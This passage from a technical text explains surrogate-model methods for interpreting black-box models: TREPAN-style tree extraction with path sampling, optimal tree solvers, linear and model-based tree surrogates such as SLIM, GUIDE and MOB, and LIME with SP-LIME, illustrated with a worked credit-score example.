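Their algorithm starts by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, as the previous section described, because one can sample directly from any part of such a mixture. In an ordinary tree, the conditions on the path to a node always reduce to a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so they define a box. To draw an input inside the box, the algorithm multiplies each Gaussian's weight by the share of its mass that lies in the box, then picks a Gaussian by the new weights. It draws each feature from that Gaussian's bell curve, cut off at the limits, so every draw lands in the box however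 deep the node is.

Suppose the mixture for the credit data consists of two equally weighted Gaussians centred at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), each with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both features. A node requires income above 0. The first Gaussian has 2.3% of its mass there and the second has 97.7%, so the algorithm picks the second 97.7% of the time. It then draws an income above 0 and a history around 0.5. High incomes therefore mostly come with long histories, as they do among real applicants, even though the algorithm draws the two features separately. TREPAN with a single set of marginals would have drawn short histories as often as long ones.

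Bastani and colleagues use a fixed number of fresh queries for each cut and choose cuts by Gini impurity, as CART does. Like TREPAN, their algorithm grows the most promising leaf first, but it ranks leaves by how much their best cut would reduce impurity, weighted by the share of inputs that reach them. This ranking avoids a problem in TREPAN, which tends to work on leaves that no single cut can improve.

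### What the convergence theorem promises

Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges as the number of queries grows. The limit is a tree they call $T^*$, which is what the greedy procedure would produce if it knew every probability exactly instead of estimating it from queries. Write $g_n$ for the tree extracted with $n$ queries per cut and $P$ for the fitted mixture. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an $n$ for which

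$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[g_n(x)=T^*(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random queries. The proof assumes that the density of $P$ is continuous and bounded and covers a limited range, that no two cuts tie for best, and that the trees are complete down to a fixed depth.

The theorem does not guarantee that $T^*$ is close to $f$. If the analyst allows only one cut in the tree for the lender's decisions, $T^*$ approves everyone with an income above 0, and its agreement rate stays at 75% however many queries the analyst sends. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from $P$. If the mixture describes real applicants badly, two trees that agree on nearly all inputs from $P$ may still disagree about many real people. The theorem also does not give a value for $n$.

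Given enough queries, the shape of the tree doesn't depend on which inputs happened to be in the sample. The remaining error comes from the size limit, the greedy choice of cuts and the choice of $P$.

### Fidelity and stability in practice

The baseline in these experiments is the plain recipe, CART trained on the outputs of $f$ for the original training inputs. The new algorithm had higher fidelity in all 12 comparisons, but the margins varied a good deal, as this selection shows. Higher is better for F1 and agreement, and lower is better for squared error.

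| Task | Model being copied | Measure | Path sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Skin disease | random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Skin disease | neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Student grades | random forest | mean squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | neural network | mean squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Driving a car up a hill | controller | agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
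| Balancing a pendulum | controller | mean squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

On classification tasks the gain was often a point or less. The largest gain was for the prostate cancer forest, which also had the smallest dataset, with 97 patients. This fits the idea that extra queries help most where real data is scarce. A tree that did better in the comparison could still be a poor copy of the model, as the student grades show. Grades run to 20, and an error of 4.27 means the tree typically missed the neural network's prediction by about two grade points. The tree fitted to the random forest typically missed by 0.6 points.

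A comparison with "born-again trees" isolates the effect of sampling within the box. Breiman, who co-invented CART, and Shang proposed these trees in a 1996 technical report. They are also trained on artificial inputs labelled by the complex model, but according to Bastani and colleagues they rely on rejection sampling. Both methods drew from the same Gaussian mixture in the test, so the difference was in how many usable inputs reached the deeper nodes. The born-again trees had lower fidelity at every tree size, both on the diabetes forest and on a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

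They were also less stable. Bastani and colleagues used each method to extract ten trees from the same diabetes forest, then counted how many nodes in matching positions had the same feature and threshold in each pair of trees.

| Setting for the number of samples | Path sampling | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

With ten times as many samples, path sampling gained 15 percentage points and the born-again trees gained only three, presumably because rejection discarded most of their extra inputs before they reached the lower nodes. But even at 20,000 samples per cut, a third of the nodes still differed between two trees fitted to the same forest. The measure is strict, since one different cut near the top affects every node below it, and two trees with different nodes can still give similar answers.

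### Faults that extracted trees brought to light

In a shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) deliberately introduced a common mistake to see whether a tree would reveal it. They trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and left in a feature that recorded how long it took to return. Trees with only seven nodes exposed the error. The feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the top of six.

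For the student grades, gender appeared in the trees for seven out of ten random forests, usually at the fourth or fifth level. In those seven forests, the predicted grades of male and female students differed by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. In the three forests whose trees did not include gender, the average difference was still 0.25 points. A feature missing from a surrogate tree can therefore still affect $f$, though the effect may be small. In five of the seven trees that included gender, it mattered mainly for students with low grades in another class.

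Bastani and colleagues found a fault in the diabetes forest that nobody had planted. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree rated those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician told them that these diagnoses had no known link to diabetes and suggested that such patients had simply seen a doctor recently, who might have told them how to lower their risk. The data supported this, since diabetes was more common among similar patients who had not seen a doctor recently than among those who had. The effect existed only within this group of patients, so a ranking of features over the whole population would have missed it. None of the diagnoses in that branch ranked among the forest's 40 most influential features.

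In each of these cases, the researchers used the tree to form hypotheses and then checked them against the forest or the data. This is sensible because many nodes change from one extraction to the next.

### Optimal trees on the black box's labels

TREPAN and its successors address the shortage of data, but they still choose cuts greedily, and this has a cost of its own. Return to the credit score and its four-leaf tree with an R-squared of 0.64. The following tree also has four leaves:

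| Credit history | Income | Value at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | any | 0 |
| above 0 | below −1/3 | −4/3 |
| above 0 | −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 |
| above 0 | above 1/3 | 4/3 |

Its R-squared is 0.76. CART can't find it, because the first cut is on history and gains nothing until the cuts on income follow. (The tree is no use for decisions, where it agrees with the lender only 67% of the time, but that wasn't what it was meant to copy.)

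Programs that search for the best tree of a given size, rather than the best next cut, have improved a lot in recent years. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys them. Solvers such as GOSDT (2020) and MurTree (2022) divide the search into subproblems, store the solutions for reuse, and skip any part of the search that provably can't beat the best tree found so far. SPLIT (2025) is much faster because it searches exhaustively only for the upper levels of the tree and cuts greedily near the leaves, and its trees are still close to optimal. Several studies found that, on ordinary prediction tasks, optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones.

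Vidal and Ferry point out that the same solvers could produce surrogates if the analyst replaced the true labels with the outputs of the black box. The solver would then minimize

$$L(g,f)+\lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures the disagreement between the two models, $R$ measures the size of the tree, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement the analyst will accept to save a node. They offer this as a possibility and report no fidelity results for it. Among existing tree surrogates for neural networks, the survey still lists TREPAN as a classic example, three decades on.

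The idea looks promising but doesn't replace querying. A solver finds the best tree for the inputs it receives, but with 25 patients in a leaf, that tree may still be a poor copy of $f$ elsewhere. Path sampling is also hard to combine with an exhaustive search, because it adds data for one node at a time, while the solver compares huge numbers of trees with different nodes. The analyst would probably have to draw one very large set of queries in advance. That may be practical, since the running time of solvers like GOSDT and MurTree depends mainly on the number of features and possible thresholds. A model with hundreds of continuous features is therefore difficult. An analyst can round the features into a few bands, but the surrogate can then split only at the edges of those bands.

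For tree ensembles such as random forests, Vidal and Schiffer introduced an exact method in 2020. It builds a single tree that gives the same prediction as the ensemble on every input. Like Breiman and Shang, they called the results born-again trees, though the two methods have little in common. The single tree can be large, which a later section discusses.

Other recent algorithms return many good trees instead of one. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Arslan and colleagues that lists small decision trees in order, starting with the best, so the user can stop after as many as needed. Researchers developed these methods for ordinary prediction, where many different trees are often about equally accurate, but surrogates have the same problem. CART's four-leaf tree for the credit score cuts income first and history second. A tree that cuts history at 0 first and income at 0 second has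 the same four leaves and makes the same predictions. Someone who assumes the top feature is the most important would choose income from the first tree and history from the second. With a list of all the trees that copy $f$ about equally well, the analyst could check which cuts appear in every tree and give little weight to the rest.

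## Fitting linear and piecewise-linear models to a whole model

A linear surrogate has one coefficient per feature, so it is shorter than most trees. The usual way to fit one is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared difference between $g$ and $f$ over the query distribution.

### The least-squares projection

Mathematicians call the result a projection. Linear formulas form a flat surface in the space of all possible scoring functions, and least squares finds the point on that surface closest to $f$. The error that remains is at right angles to the surface, like a perpendicular dropped from a point to a plane. In practice this means that the error averages zero and has no correlation with any feature:

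$$E[f-g]=0,\qquad E[x_1(f-g)]=0,\qquad E[x_2(f-g)]=0,$$

where $E$ is the average over the query distribution. If the error did correlate with income, a different coefficient on income would reduce it.

These equations determine the surrogate. In the credit example both features average 0 and are independent, so the intercept is $E[f]=0$ and the coefficients are

$$\beta_1=\frac{E[x_1f]}{E[x_1^2]}=1+2E[x_2]=1,\qquad \beta_2=\frac{E[x_2f]}{E[x_2^2]}=2E[x_1]=0.$$

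The best linear surrogate is therefore $g=x_1$, with an R-squared of 3/7, or about 0.43. Because the error is uncorrelated with $g$, R-squared also equals the variance of $g$ divided by the variance of $f$, which is $(1/3)/(7/9)$.

### What the coefficients average

If $f$ were linear, the coefficient on income would be the effect of one more unit of income on any applicant's score. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains that when $f$ has curves or interactions, the coefficient is instead a weighted average of many different slopes. The credit score's slope for income runs from −1 for the shortest histories to 3 for the longest and averages 1. For a quarter of applicants, including the refused one, the slope is negative, so the coefficient has the wrong sign.

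The coefficient of 0 on history is even more misleading. The slope for history is $2x_1$, which is positive for high earners and negative for low earners, and these cancel out on average. The absolute value of the slope averages 1 for history and 1.25 for income, so the surrogate leaves out a feature that has 80% as much effect as the one it keeps.

The coefficients also change with the query distribution. If the applicants' histories averaged −0.6, the coefficient on income would be −0.2, even though the lender's formula was the same. This matters when an analyst deliberately sends extra queries to one region. If half the queries go to histories below −0.5, where only a quarter of applicants are, the coefficient on income drops from 1 to 0.5. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) corrects for this when inputs are evenly spread by weighting each query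 by the inverse of its sampling density. Here, each query with a history below −0.5 would count a third as much as each of the others, and the coefficient would return to 1.

When an effect is curved, the slope of the best-fitting line is a weighted average of the curve's slopes. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) restates a 1996 theorem of Yitzhaki's that the weights are highest at the feature's average and fall to zero at the ends of its range. For a feature spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the weights are proportional to $(b-x)(x-a)$, according to *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (2021). For example, if the score is $x_1^3$ and $x_1$ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the curve's slope averages 1, but the best line has a slope of only 0.6 because the curve is steepest near the ends, where the weights are smallest. If a model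 treats only the very highest earners differently, the coefficient on income may hardly reflect it.

Random forests have no useful slopes to average, since their outputs change in steps. For a single feature, *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) instead averages the slopes of the lines through every pair of points, weighting each slope by the squared distance between the two inputs. This average equals the least-squares coefficient. With several features, the analyst first subtracts the part of each feature that the others predict linearly.

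### What a linear surrogate leaves out

Plotting the error $f-g$ shows what the linear formula can't express. If the error bends when plotted against one feature, $f$ is curved in that feature. Interactions are harder to see. In the credit example, the error is $2x_1x_2$, which averages 0 at every income and at every length of history, so plots against either feature alone look flat. Only by looking at both features together can the analyst see that the error averages 0.5 where income and history are both above 0 or both below, and −0.5 elsewhere.

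An additive model deals with the curvature. It has the form

$$g(x)=\beta_0+h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2),$$

where each $h$ is a curve, often a spline (a curve joined together from simple pieces). *Approximation Trees* (2018) names additive models and decision trees as the common choices for copying a black box. Suppose the lender adds $x_2^2$ to its score. The best linear surrogate still ignores history and has an R-squared of 0.38. An additive surrogate recovers the new term exactly and reaches 0.49. The other 51% of the variance comes from the interaction, and with independent queries no choice of curves can capture any of it.

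If $f$ has no interactions, one additive model may be enough. In *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), Hu, Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, on data from a formula with eight separate effects, most of them curved. A single additive model reproduced XGBoost's predictions on test data with an R-squared of 0.998.

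Correlated features make the interpretation harder. Take the applicants whose income and history are always within 0.5 of each other. Since

$$2x_1x_2=x_1^2+x_2^2-(x_1-x_2)^2$$

and the last term never exceeds 0.25 for these applicants, the additive surrogate $g=-0.08+x_1+x_1^2+x_2^2$ has an R-squared of 0.99 on them without any interaction term. But its income curve slopes downward below −0.5. A reader would conclude that extra income hurts people with low incomes, when $f$ actually penalises extra income for people with short histories.

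### A separate line for each region

Like an ordinary decision tree, a model-based tree uses yes-or-no conditions to divide the inputs into regions, but each leaf contains a linear or additive formula instead of a constant. The splits are meant to capture interactions between inputs, leaving the formulas to capture the remaining effects.

Suppose the tree splits the credit data on history at 0. History averages 0.5 on one side and −0.5 on the other, so the income coefficients are $1+2(0.5)=2$ and $1+2(-0.5)=0$. Income still averages 0 on both sides, which keeps the history coefficients at 0:

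$$g(x)=\begin{cases}2x_1 & \text{if } x_2>0\\ 0 & \text{if } x_2\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The mean squared error falls from 4/9 to 1/9, and R-squared rises to 6/7, or 0.86. The same split did not improve the fit of a tree with constant leaves. However, this surrogate gives everyone with a short history a score of 0, so it refuses them all and still matches only 75% of the lender's decisions. Splitting the short histories again at −0.5 gives income slopes of −0.5, 0.5 and 2, from the shortest histories to the longest. With these three leaves, the surrogate has an R-squared of 0.91 and matches every decision.

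Higher fidelity takes many more regions, because the slope for income changes gradually with history. With $k$ equal bands of history,

$$R^2=1-\frac{4}{7k^2},$$

so an R-squared of 0.99 requires eight bands. The surrogate also jumps at each boundary. For an applicant with an income of 1, the two-leaf surrogate goes from 0 to 2 as history passes 0, while the true score moves smoothly through 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since two nearly identical cases can get quite different predictions.

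### How SLIM, GUIDE and MOB choose a split

SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models), which Hu and colleagues developed at the bank Wells Fargo, chooses each split by trying every candidate threshold for every feature. It fits a model on each side of the threshold, adds up the squared errors, and keeps the split with the lowest total. With 100 features and 50 thresholds each, that means fitting 10,000 models for one split. SLIM makes this feasible by sorting the inputs into bins and computing the sums needed for least squares once per bin, so it never has to go back to the individual inputs.

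In the credit example, SLIM would find a tie, because splitting income at 0 also gives an R-squared of 6/7, with the formulas $x_1+x_2$ for high earners and $x_1-x_2$ for low earners. With a finite sample, the tree SLIM returns depends on chance.

To interpret a split, Hu and colleagues compare each feature's curve before and after it. The feature whose curve changes most is the one that interacts most with the feature SLIM split on. They applied this to an XGBoost model of hourly bicycle rentals, where the first split separated working days from weekends and holidays. The hour-of-day curve accounted for over 98% of the change, because rentals peak at commuting times on working days and between 10 am and 4 pm on other days. After a second split, on temperature, the tree had three leaves and an R-squared of 0.986 on test data.

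Trying every threshold favours features with many possible thresholds. Loibl (2023), in *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, ran SLIM on pure noise. It split on each of two continuous features about 35% of the time, but on a feature with 11 possible values only 7% of the time. To avoid this bias, GUIDE (2002) and MOB (2008) choose the feature with a statistical test before looking for a threshold. This worked in Loibl's tests with numerical features, but all the algorithms showed some bias when categorical features or real interactions were present.

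GUIDE fits one model to the whole node and keeps only the sign of each error. It then tests whether positive and negative errors are unevenly spread across bands of one feature or across combinations of two features. In the credit example, the single-feature tests would find nothing, because half the errors are positive at every income and every length of history. The test on combinations would detect the interaction. GUIDE would then try a split on each of the two features and keep the better one.

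MOB (model-based recursive partitioning) tests whether the coefficients are stable. It sorts the inputs by one feature and calculates which way each coefficient would move to fit each input better. If the coefficients are stable, these directions vary at random. In the credit example, a lower income coefficient fits short histories better and a higher one fits long histories better, so MOB would detect instability along history. It would also detect instability along income, because the history coefficient changes with income. MOB splits on the feature with the most significant instability and searches for the best threshold. A related algorithm, CTree, uses a test that is better at detecting gradual changes but worse at abrupt ones.

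MOB stops splitting when the test finds no significant instability. This rule does little to limit the size of a surrogate, because the outputs of $f$ may contain no noise, and with enough queries the test can detect even trivial instability. Loibl fitted MOB to 5,000 cases from a formula with one smooth interaction. Trees fitted to the noisy outcomes averaged between 17 and 22 leaves, depending on the significance level, while every tree fitted to the predictions of a regression model trained on those outcomes had 64 leaves, the most the depth limit allowed. An analyst using MOB for a surrogate should therefore limit the tree's size directly.

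### Which algorithm suits which black box

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared the four algorithms on XGBoost models trained on data from three invented formulas. The first formula has a smooth interaction between two numerical features, like the credit score. In the second, the slope of one feature jumps between four groups. The third combines smooth interactions with groups. The table gives the average number of leaves and R-squared on test data over 100 repetitions, for trees with linear formulas in the leaves.

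| Algorithm | Smooth interaction | Distinct groups | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.8 leaves, 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.5 leaves, 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 leaves, 0.991 | 14.6 leaves, 0.977 | 14.9 leaves, 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 leaves, 0.990 | 13.5 leaves, 0.956 | 15.1 leaves, 0.974 |

SLIM and GUIDE are clearly better for a black box that treats distinct groups differently. They found the four groups every time, while MOB and CTree mostly split on the feature whose slope changes instead of the features that define the groups. But the black box must have learned sharp boundaries between the groups. When Herbinger and colleagues replaced XGBoost with a smoother model that blurred these boundaries, SLIM's trees had between 4 and 16 leaves, with an average of 8.6.

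For smooth interactions, the four algorithms were about equally faithful, but MOB and CTree were more stable than the other two. With a stricter stopping rule, SLIM's trees for the smooth formula had 2 to 14 leaves, depending on the random sample, while MOB's had 9 to 15. Herbinger and colleagues also compared trees with equal numbers of leaves and measured how often two trees agreed on whether a pair of inputs belonged in the same region. Trees from MOB and CTree usually agreed more often, though Loibl describes the difference on the combined formula as small.

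Still, about 14 leaves is a lot for a formula with a single product term. For black boxes like this, Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering an additive model with a few two-feature terms (a GA2M). With one such term for income and history, the surrogate would match the credit score exactly. If the analyst already knows which features define the groups, Herbinger and colleagues recommend MOB, which can reserve those features for splitting.

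The type of formula in the leaves also affects how the tree splits. In another experiment, the black box had learned several curved effects along with its interactions, and SLIM stopped splitting a region once its R-squared passed 0.9. With linear leaves, the trees averaged 20 leaves, and 61% of the splits were on features that weren't in any interaction. SLIM was using those splits to approximate curves, so a reader who took each split as a sign of an interaction would usually be wrong. With splines in the leaves, the trees averaged two leaves and had higher fidelity (0.930 against 0.902).

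Loibl also tested the algorithms on models that calculate the present value of life-insurance benefits under fictitious tariffs. The results below are for an annuity, on 100,000 test cases, with splines in every leaf.

| Surrogate | Leaves | R-squared | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One additive model | 1 | 0.927 | 16.4 |
| SLIM | 8 | 0.997 | 4.3 |
| GUIDE | 8 | 0.996 | 5.0 |
| MOB | 8 | 0.995 | 5.3 |
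| CTree | 8 | 0.993 | 5.3 |
| SLIM, deeper tree | 105 | 0.9999 | 1.1 |

One feature, the increment factor, changed the effects of many others. SLIM and GUIDE used it for most of their splits, which probably explains their lead among the eight-leaf trees. The lead almost disappeared in the deeper trees, where all four algorithms had an R-squared above 0.999 and the same largest error. However, those trees had around 100 leaves, too many for anyone to read.

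For an endowment policy, which pays a lump sum, a single linear formula had an R-squared of 0.985 and a single additive model 0.994. An eight-leaf SLIM tree with splines raised this only to 0.999, but it cut the largest error from 0.038 to 0.017. Loibl notes that insurers face strict limits on the largest error, to protect individual customers, so the extra regions may be worth adding even when the average fit is already good.

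## Fitting a linear model around one prediction

A model-based tree needs more regions as $f$ gets more complicated, and eventually it has too many for anyone to read. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) avoids this by explaining one case at a time, each with its own short linear formula. More than 20,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its many variants.

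### The objective

For a case $x$, Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \ \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

$G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, such as all linear formulas. The function $\pi_x$ gives each query a weight, which is largest at $x$ and falls with distance. $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ under those weights. $\Omega$ measures complexity, so a longer formula is chosen only if it matches $f$ much better.

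This framework would allow trees or rule lists, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear formulas with

$$\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which the next section discusses. Their $\Omega$ is 0 for a formula with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for any longer one. In practice, therefore, the analyst sets a hard limit on length and LIME looks for the best match within it.

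The symbols $z$ and $z'$ stand for the same query in two forms. The black box receives $z$, an input of the kind it normally handles, while the surrogate receives $z'$, the interpretable representation. This is a list of ones and zeros that record which recognisable parts of the original are still there. LIME can therefore explain models whose own features mean nothing to a reader. One classifier in the original experiments turned each review into an average of word embeddings (lists of numbers learned for each word), and LIME could still explain its predictions in terms of words.

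### One explanation from start to finish

Suppose a classifier $f$ gives a film review with 50 distinct words a 0.9 probability of being positive, and an analyst wants to know why. LIME represents the review as a list of 50 ones, one for each distinct word. It then makes several thousand copies with words deleted at random, changing the ones for deleted words to zeros. Running $f$ on every copy produces a table with 50 columns for the words and one for the probability. LIME weights each row by how much of the review is left.

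LIME next chooses the $K$ words. Checking every set is too slow, since there are about 16 million ways to choose six words from 50. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the penalty is heavy enough, every coefficient is zero. As LIME reduces the penalty, coefficients become non-zero, usually one at a time, and LIME stops when $K$ of them are non-zero.

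The penalty also makes the nonzero coefficients too small. LIME therefore keeps the chosen words but fits new coefficients by weighted least squares. A coefficient of 0.2 on "moving" means that, in the fitted formula, the word adds 0.2 to the probability that the review is positive.

The running time depends on the number of queries and the speed of $f$, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 queries. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

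According to its documentation, the published LIME software departs from this procedure by using the Lasso only if the analyst asks for it. By default, if $K$ is six or less, the software selects features by adding them one at a time. Otherwise it fits a linear model with all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and feature value. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that this penalty hardly matters with 5,000 queries and a few dozen words. The software also returns an R-squared with every explanation, so an analyst can report the fit without calculating it separately.

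### Text, images and tables

The steps are the same for every kind of input, but the interpretable representation and the way of making queries differ. The table describes the software's default settings.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the surrogate receives | Whether each distinct word is present | Whether each patch of similar pixels is intact | Whether each feature is in the same band as in the original case |
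| How LIME makes a query | Picks how many words to delete, then deletes that many at random | Tosses a coin for each patch and repaints the losing ones | Picks a band at random for each feature, then a value within the band |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Number of queries | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In text, deleting a word means deleting every occurrence of it. LIME only ever removes words, so it can't discover that a word missing from the review would have changed the prediction. Cosine distance depends only on the share of distinct words deleted, $t$, and Mardaoui and Garreau write the default weight as

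$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25.$$

For a review with ten distinct words, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 with five words missing and 0.02 with nine.

For images, an algorithm first divides the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that when a coin toss removes a superpixel, LIME by default paints it in its average colour. They point out that if a superpixel already has nearly the same colour throughout, repainting it changes almost nothing, so its coefficient will be close to zero even if the network relies on it. A patch of clean snow would be an example. The analyst can instead choose a fixed replacement colour, such as the grey Ribeiro and colleagues used in their original paper.

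Superpixels cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no particular patch accounts for the label.

LIME explains each of an image classifier's possible classes separately. For a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, Inception's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The superpixels LIME selected for electric guitar included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

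The coefficients for an image are not the slopes of $f$ at that image, because most queries are far from it. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for smooth models, the coefficients resemble slopes averaged along the path from the original image to the fully repainted one. They tested this on three large networks by comparing the five most important superpixels from LIME with the five from the averaged slopes. The number of shared superpixels divided by the number that appear in at least one list averaged between 0.35 and 0.43, while random lists would score about 0.05. Computing the averaged slopes takes 20 evaluations instead of 1,000, but it requires access to the network's gradients.

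Tables need an extra step because a feature such as income is not simply present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME divides each numerical feature into four bands that hold equal shares of the training data. For the refused credit applicant at (0.5, −0.8), the interpretable features are "income above 0 and up to 0.5" and "history −0.5 or below". To make a query, LIME picks one of the four bands for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the band's edges. It samples the features separately, so it can create unrealistic combinations of income and history. A coefficient compares the applicant's band with the other three bands together, so it is not a slope like the −0.6 for income at this point.

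LIME behaves as hoped in simple cases. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for tabular data, it gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that $f$ does not use, apart from sampling noise. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau show that if $f$ only checks whether one particular word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If $f$ is the sum of two models, each of its coefficients is the sum of the corresponding coefficients for those models.

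### A two-word review by hand

Suppose the whole review is "not bad". The classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive, but only 0.3 if one or both words are missing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we query each of the four versions once and halve its weight for every missing word.

| Version | Output of $f$ | Weight | Output of $g$ | Error $f-g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
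| "not" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| "bad" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| (empty) | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Weighted least squares gives

$$g(z')=0.03+0.4\,z'_{\text{not}}+0.4\,z'_{\text{bad}},$$

where each $z'$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing.

Each coefficient is a weighted average of two effects. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.6 if "bad" is still there and has no effect if "bad" is gone. The versions with "bad" have a total weight of 1.5 and those without it have 0.75, so the first effect counts twice as much as the second, and the average is 0.4. The same reasoning applies to "bad".

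The weighted sum of squared errors is 0.04. The weighted sum of squared differences between the outputs of $f$ and their weighted average (0.57) is 0.20. R-squared is therefore $1-0.04/0.20=0.80$, well above LIME's average of about 0.5 in the tests by Khadka and colleagues.

Even so, the explanation is misleading. Neither word changes the score without the other, but the explanation suggests that "bad" is a positive word worth 0.4, and that a review with only one of the two words would still score 0.43. A classifier that did start at 0.03 and add 0.4 for each word would get the same coefficients. Only the R-squared would differ, at 1 instead of 0.80, and an R-squared of 0.80 doesn't show what the linear model leaves out.

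Longer inputs have the same problem. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that when $f$ responds only to a combination of words, LIME gives large coefficients to those words and small ones to the rest, but doesn't show the connection between them. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui studied a model that outputs 1 if it detects a certain shape and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it extends over two, each gets about 0.5 when the kernel is wide, even if only a tiny part of the shape falls in the second. With three superpixels, each gets about 0.25. The size of a coefficient therefore depends partly on where the segmentation algorithm places the boundaries between superpixels.

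A small decision tree would solve the problem for "not bad". It would check for "not", then for "bad", and reproduce all four outputs with three leaves. Ribeiro and colleagues left trees for future work. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the choice of surrogate has since received more attention than any other part of the framework, and decision trees are now a typical alternative to linear models. An analyst who prefers a linear formula can add a term for the pair of words, but a review with 50 distinct words has 1,225 possible pairs.

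### SP-LIME

A reader can't learn much about the whole model from one explanation, and thousands of explanations would take too long to read. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, picks a few explanations to represent the rest. "SP" stands for "submodular pick", after the mathematical property the selection method relies on.

SP-LIME starts by explaining many cases. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute value of the coefficient on word $j$ in explanation $i$. The importance of a word is

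$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

so words that matter in many explanations have high scores. The aim is to choose a set $V$ of at most $B$ explanations in which the words have the greatest total importance, counting each word only once:

$$c(V)=\sum_j I_j\cdot \mathbb 1\big[\,W_{ij}>0\text{ for some } i\in V\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues call this total "coverage", but it measures the share of important features that the user gets to see, not the share of inputs for which the explanations hold.

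Suppose there are five explanations in which every coefficient is 1. Two contain "plot" and "acting", one contains "plot" and "music", and two contain only "price". The importance scores are 1.73 for "plot", 1.41 for "acting" and "price", and 1 for "music". SP-LIME first picks one of the explanations with "plot" and "acting", whose scores total 3.15. The other explanation with those two words would add nothing, the one with "music" would add 1, and either one with "price" would add 1.41, so SP-LIME next picks one with "price".

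Finding the best set of explanations is computationally hard in general, so SP-LIME builds the set one explanation at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most to the total. Because an explanation's contribution never increases as the set grows, this procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% ($1-1/e$) of the best possible total. By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and shows five of the explanations.

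The guarantee concerns only which features appear. In the credit example, a local linear formula normally uses both income and history, so the first explanation shows every feature, a second adds nothing, and SP-LIME has no basis for choosing between applicants. SP-LIME also ignores the signs of the coefficients, because $W$ holds absolute values. If it happened to pick applicants with long histories, the user would conclude that more income always helps and miss the reversal that affects people like the refused applicant. For models with few features, picking explanations whose coefficients differ would make more sense.

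Images are also difficult, because the superpixels of one picture don't correspond to those of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as colour, but left the question open.

### The original experiments

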